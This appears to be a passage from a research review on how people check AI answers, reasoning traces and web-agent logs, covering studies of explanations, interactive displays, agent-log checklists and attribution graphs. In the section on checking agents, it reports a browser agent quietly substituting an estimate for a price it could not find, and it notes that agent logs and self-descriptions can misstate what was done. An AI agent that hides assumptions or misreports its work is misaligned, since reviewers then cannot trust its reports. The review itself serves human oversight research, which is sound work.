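Explanations made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Sources alone gave the best average here, but if people behaved the same way with a better model, explanations and sources together would give a better average once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. People would still accept more of the model's mistakes with both than with sources alone.

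Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources a language model provides.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Readers can therefore find mistakes from the text of an explanation, which they rarely can from a bar chart. But the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and these explanations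 were short enough for most readers to notice the contradictions. In 15,000 tokens of reasoning, the two population figures could be pages apart.

### Following a chain of reasoning

Even careful readers may not be able to tell which parts of the reasoning influenced the model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with reasoning that two models had written about easy maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people the reasoning with four sentences marked and asked which one had influenced the later sentence.

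People answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer didn't help.

One problem concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began its next step differently. Another earlier sentence gave the same distance and was an obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the original question.

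Readers who chose the obvious sentence may still have understood the argument, because they had to judge what would change if one sentence were missing, not which facts support the conclusion. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the arithmetic is right can check the facts and the steps. The poor scores matter more to someone who reads the reasoning to find out why a model made a mistake or to predict what it will do in another case.

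Raw reasoning is also hard work to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked groups of 25 people to rate either reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 or a simpler version of that reasoning. On questions from the NASA-TLX, the raw text scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for a summary and 2.92 for an explanation written afterwards. Frustration was 4.58 for the raw text, 2.04 for the summary and 2.42 for the explanation.

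The differences are large, but participants only rated the texts and didn't have to find mistakes in them. A different language model wrote the summaries and explanations, so a reviewer who reads one must troubleshoot two models, the problem Rudin described.

### Displays that organise the reasoning

A display can make long reasoning easier to read without removing any of it. Felder and colleagues built one that groups the reasoning into phases, such as finding a first solution and checking it. Each phase has a short summary that the reader can open to see the original text. They tested two versions against plain text with 18 people.

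One display, which arranged the phases as blocks, lowered the median NASA-TLX workload from 20.5 to 12.5 out of 100. The other, a timeline, lowered it to 15, but that difference wasn't significant. People also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with either display than with plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". But they didn't finish significantly faster, and they were no better at judging whether the model's answer was correct: 17 of the 18 participants judged correctly with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline.

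The problems were too easy to be a good test of judgement. One was to add 48 and half of 48, and the model checked or refined its solution in 65% of its steps on that problem. A reviewer who could see this at a glance could avoid a lot of reading.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether interactive displays help people find errors. They gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school maths problems. Some students read plain text, while others could step through highlighted text, lines of simple code, or a diagram that linked each number to the calculation that used it.

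| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90% in the first column. The second column is more informative because students had to say where the error was. All three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on both measures. The differences in time between pairs of displays weren't significant.

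This is good evidence that people can find more mistakes when the same reasoning is better presented. But the solutions had only four to seven steps, and the displays also listed the facts in the question and gave matching numbers the same colour. These features make it easy to spot a wrongly copied number but might help less with a doubtful assumption. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study gives little evidence of how often the displays would lead people to reject correct solutions.

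*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting the reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong answers persuasive. It also cites a study in which people thought more highly of the help they got but didn't perform better.

### How far findings from charts apply to text

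Some findings from charts seem to carry over to text. A written explanation can also make people more willing to accept an answer and more confident in it, whether or not it is right. The effort needed to check an answer also seems to matter for text. A source that settles a question, or a diagram that shows where a number came from, makes checking easier, much as the highlighted path through a maze does.

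Written reasoning can mislead reviewers into treating length as a sign of quality, or assuming that the sentence that sounds decisive was the one that influenced the model. Findings about how people misread charts are less relevant here, because people reading a paragraph won't confuse log-odds with percentage points or forget to add the baseline.

Steyvers et al. and Kim et al. compared answers with and without an explanation, but their explanations were at most a paragraph long. In the studies of step-by-step reasoning, every participant saw some form of the reasoning, so these studies can show that one display is better than another, but not whether a reviewer would do better with the answer alone. The participants were also mostly students and online volunteers, not professionals with a queue of cases.

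### Checking what an agent did

An agent can produce a plausible answer after a small early mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that controls a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 participants ended up with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate, which only three of the users noticed. The agent's log recorded each step, but participants found it long and repetitive.

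In a follow-up with 12 employees, most of whom had taken part before, the researchers tried three shorter accounts of an agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible plan but leave out a careless step. Reviewing a wrong answer took about nine minutes with the checklist, seven with the flowchart, and five with the summary. But each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

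In a final test, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and compared this version with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary log and 37 of 48 with the checklist added. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants took 230 seconds to catch an error with the checklist and 271 without it, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

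The new display also made people more confident when they missed a mistake, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 on average instead of 3.6. The design may have contributed, because the checklist followed the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave reviewers working web pages to inspect. The researchers first went through 96 agent logs by hand and found that only about three of the twelve steps in an average log were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on and opens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the reviewer can see this and correct the search on the same page.

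Fourteen people used the tool for half of their tasks and an ordinary list of links for the other half, with the full log available in both. On tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it, and rated their effort at 2.9 instead of 4.4 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, which isn't a significant difference. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

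Both new displays seem to save time, but neither clearly helps people catch more mistakes. They could still be worthwhile if reviewers spend the saved time on difficult cases, but harmful if extra confidence leads reviewers to check less. The tool by Zhang and colleagues also missed about 14% of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and a confident reviewer might not search the full log for them.

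An organisation could have another AI system do the first check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an automatic checker that agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This could greatly reduce how much of the logs people have to read, but agreeing with people doesn't prove that a checker will catch the mistakes people miss. Reviewers would also have to decide when to trust the checker.

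### AI-written code

There is less direct evidence about people reviewing code written by agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. It also cites an observation of four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output. These studies suggest that reviewers check less than a full log allows, but they can't show how many faults reviewers miss or whether the agent's commentary helps.

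One advantage of code over most written answers is that a reviewer can run it. A test can reveal a fault even if the agent's description of its work is misleading. But a test covers only the situations that someone thought to include, and if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may be based on the same mistaken assumptions.

### Diagrams of the computation inside a model

Researchers can also study a model's internal computation instead of relying on what it writes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes diagrams called *attribution graphs*. Unlike a feature attribution, an attribution graph shows the steps between input and output. Its points represent concepts active inside the model, and its arrows show how they influence one another. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows the model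 connecting Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin.

Anthropic wrote that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. It suggested that AI assistance might help people interpret graphs for longer texts. Automation may have reduced the hours since then, but the work would still need to be many times faster for a reviewer who has a minute or two per case. Someone also has to name the concepts in the graph, and a poorly chosen name could mislead the reader. For now, the graphs are better suited to developers who can spend hours investigating one fault.
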